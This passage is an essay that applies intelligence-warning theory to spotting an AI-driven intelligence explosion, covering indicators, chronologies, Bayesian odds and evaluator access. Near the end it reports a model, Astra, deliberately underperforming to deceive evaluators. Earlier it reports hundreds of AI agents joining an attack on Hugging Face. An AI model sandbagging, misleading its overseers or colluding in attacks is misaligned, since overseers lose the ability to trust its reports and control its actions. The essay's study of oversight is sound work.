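The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform can eliminate intelligence failures. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it according to what they already believe. Each remedy also has a drawback. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against every consensus, colleagues soon treat the objections as routine.

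One reply is that Betts and others drew mostly on famous failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl also studied attacks that defenders stopped. He found that these defenders usually had specific information about the plan and leaders willing to act on it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues that warnings range from full success to complete failure. Israel's warning in 1973 falls between the two, since a spy's message early on 6 October gave it several hours to begin calling up reserves.

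Betts's argument is strongest against reforms that only change how readily analysts raise an alarm. It is weaker against reforms that improve the information itself, since better information can reduce both misses and false alarms, as with tornado warnings. Some failures would remain, but a country that gets a day's notice instead of an hour's is much better off.

### What carries over to AI

Judging indicators by their rarity should work for AI as well. New models often bring a jump in some benchmark score, so one jump is weak evidence. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had no obvious precedent, and a simple count of indicators would have given that event too little weight.

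Another of Grabo's tools is a chronology that lists events by when they happened rather than when someone reported them. Preparations that began together may then turn out to have a common cause. For AI, this means dating a model from its first use inside the company that developed it, as METR did at Anthropic.

Evaluators could also list the steps that an AI-driven acceleration would require, just as military analysts can list what an army must do before it attacks, such as moving supplies. A company that automated its research would probably have to run many more AI agents internally, and people would probably spend fewer hours on each experiment. But a software improvement may need no visible preparation, so such a list would miss more than a military one.

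The lack of past cases is a bigger obstacle. Grabo could compare crises in Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Evaluators can therefore estimate only the bottom half of the ratio in Bayes' theorem, the chance of seeing a sign in ordinary times. If the sign appeared in one of the last 50 model releases, that chance is about 2 percent. Evaluators have to guess the chance of seeing it at the start of an intelligence explosion. If they guess 10 percent, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of an intelligence explosion by 5, and if they guess 90 percent, it multiplies them by 45.

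Deception also works differently in AI, because an enemy army tries to hide nearly all its preparations, while AI companies advertise most of their progress and hide mainly their internal models and methods. Models might also mislead evaluators, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to underperform without getting caught. Evaluators therefore need evidence that neither the company nor the model controls, similar to the departure of the Soviet families. Electricity use at data centres is one possibility, though it shows only how much computing a company does, not its purpose.

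Evaluators have a clear advantage over military analysts because they can repeat a test on the same model or design a new one within weeks. An analyst can ask for new reconnaissance but can't make the other side repeat its preparations. However, evaluators usually need the company's permission, and requests for particular signs can produce the same feedback as in RYAN. They could reduce that risk by naming the original source of each finding and by reporting what they looked for but didn't find, and how likely they were to find it if it was there.
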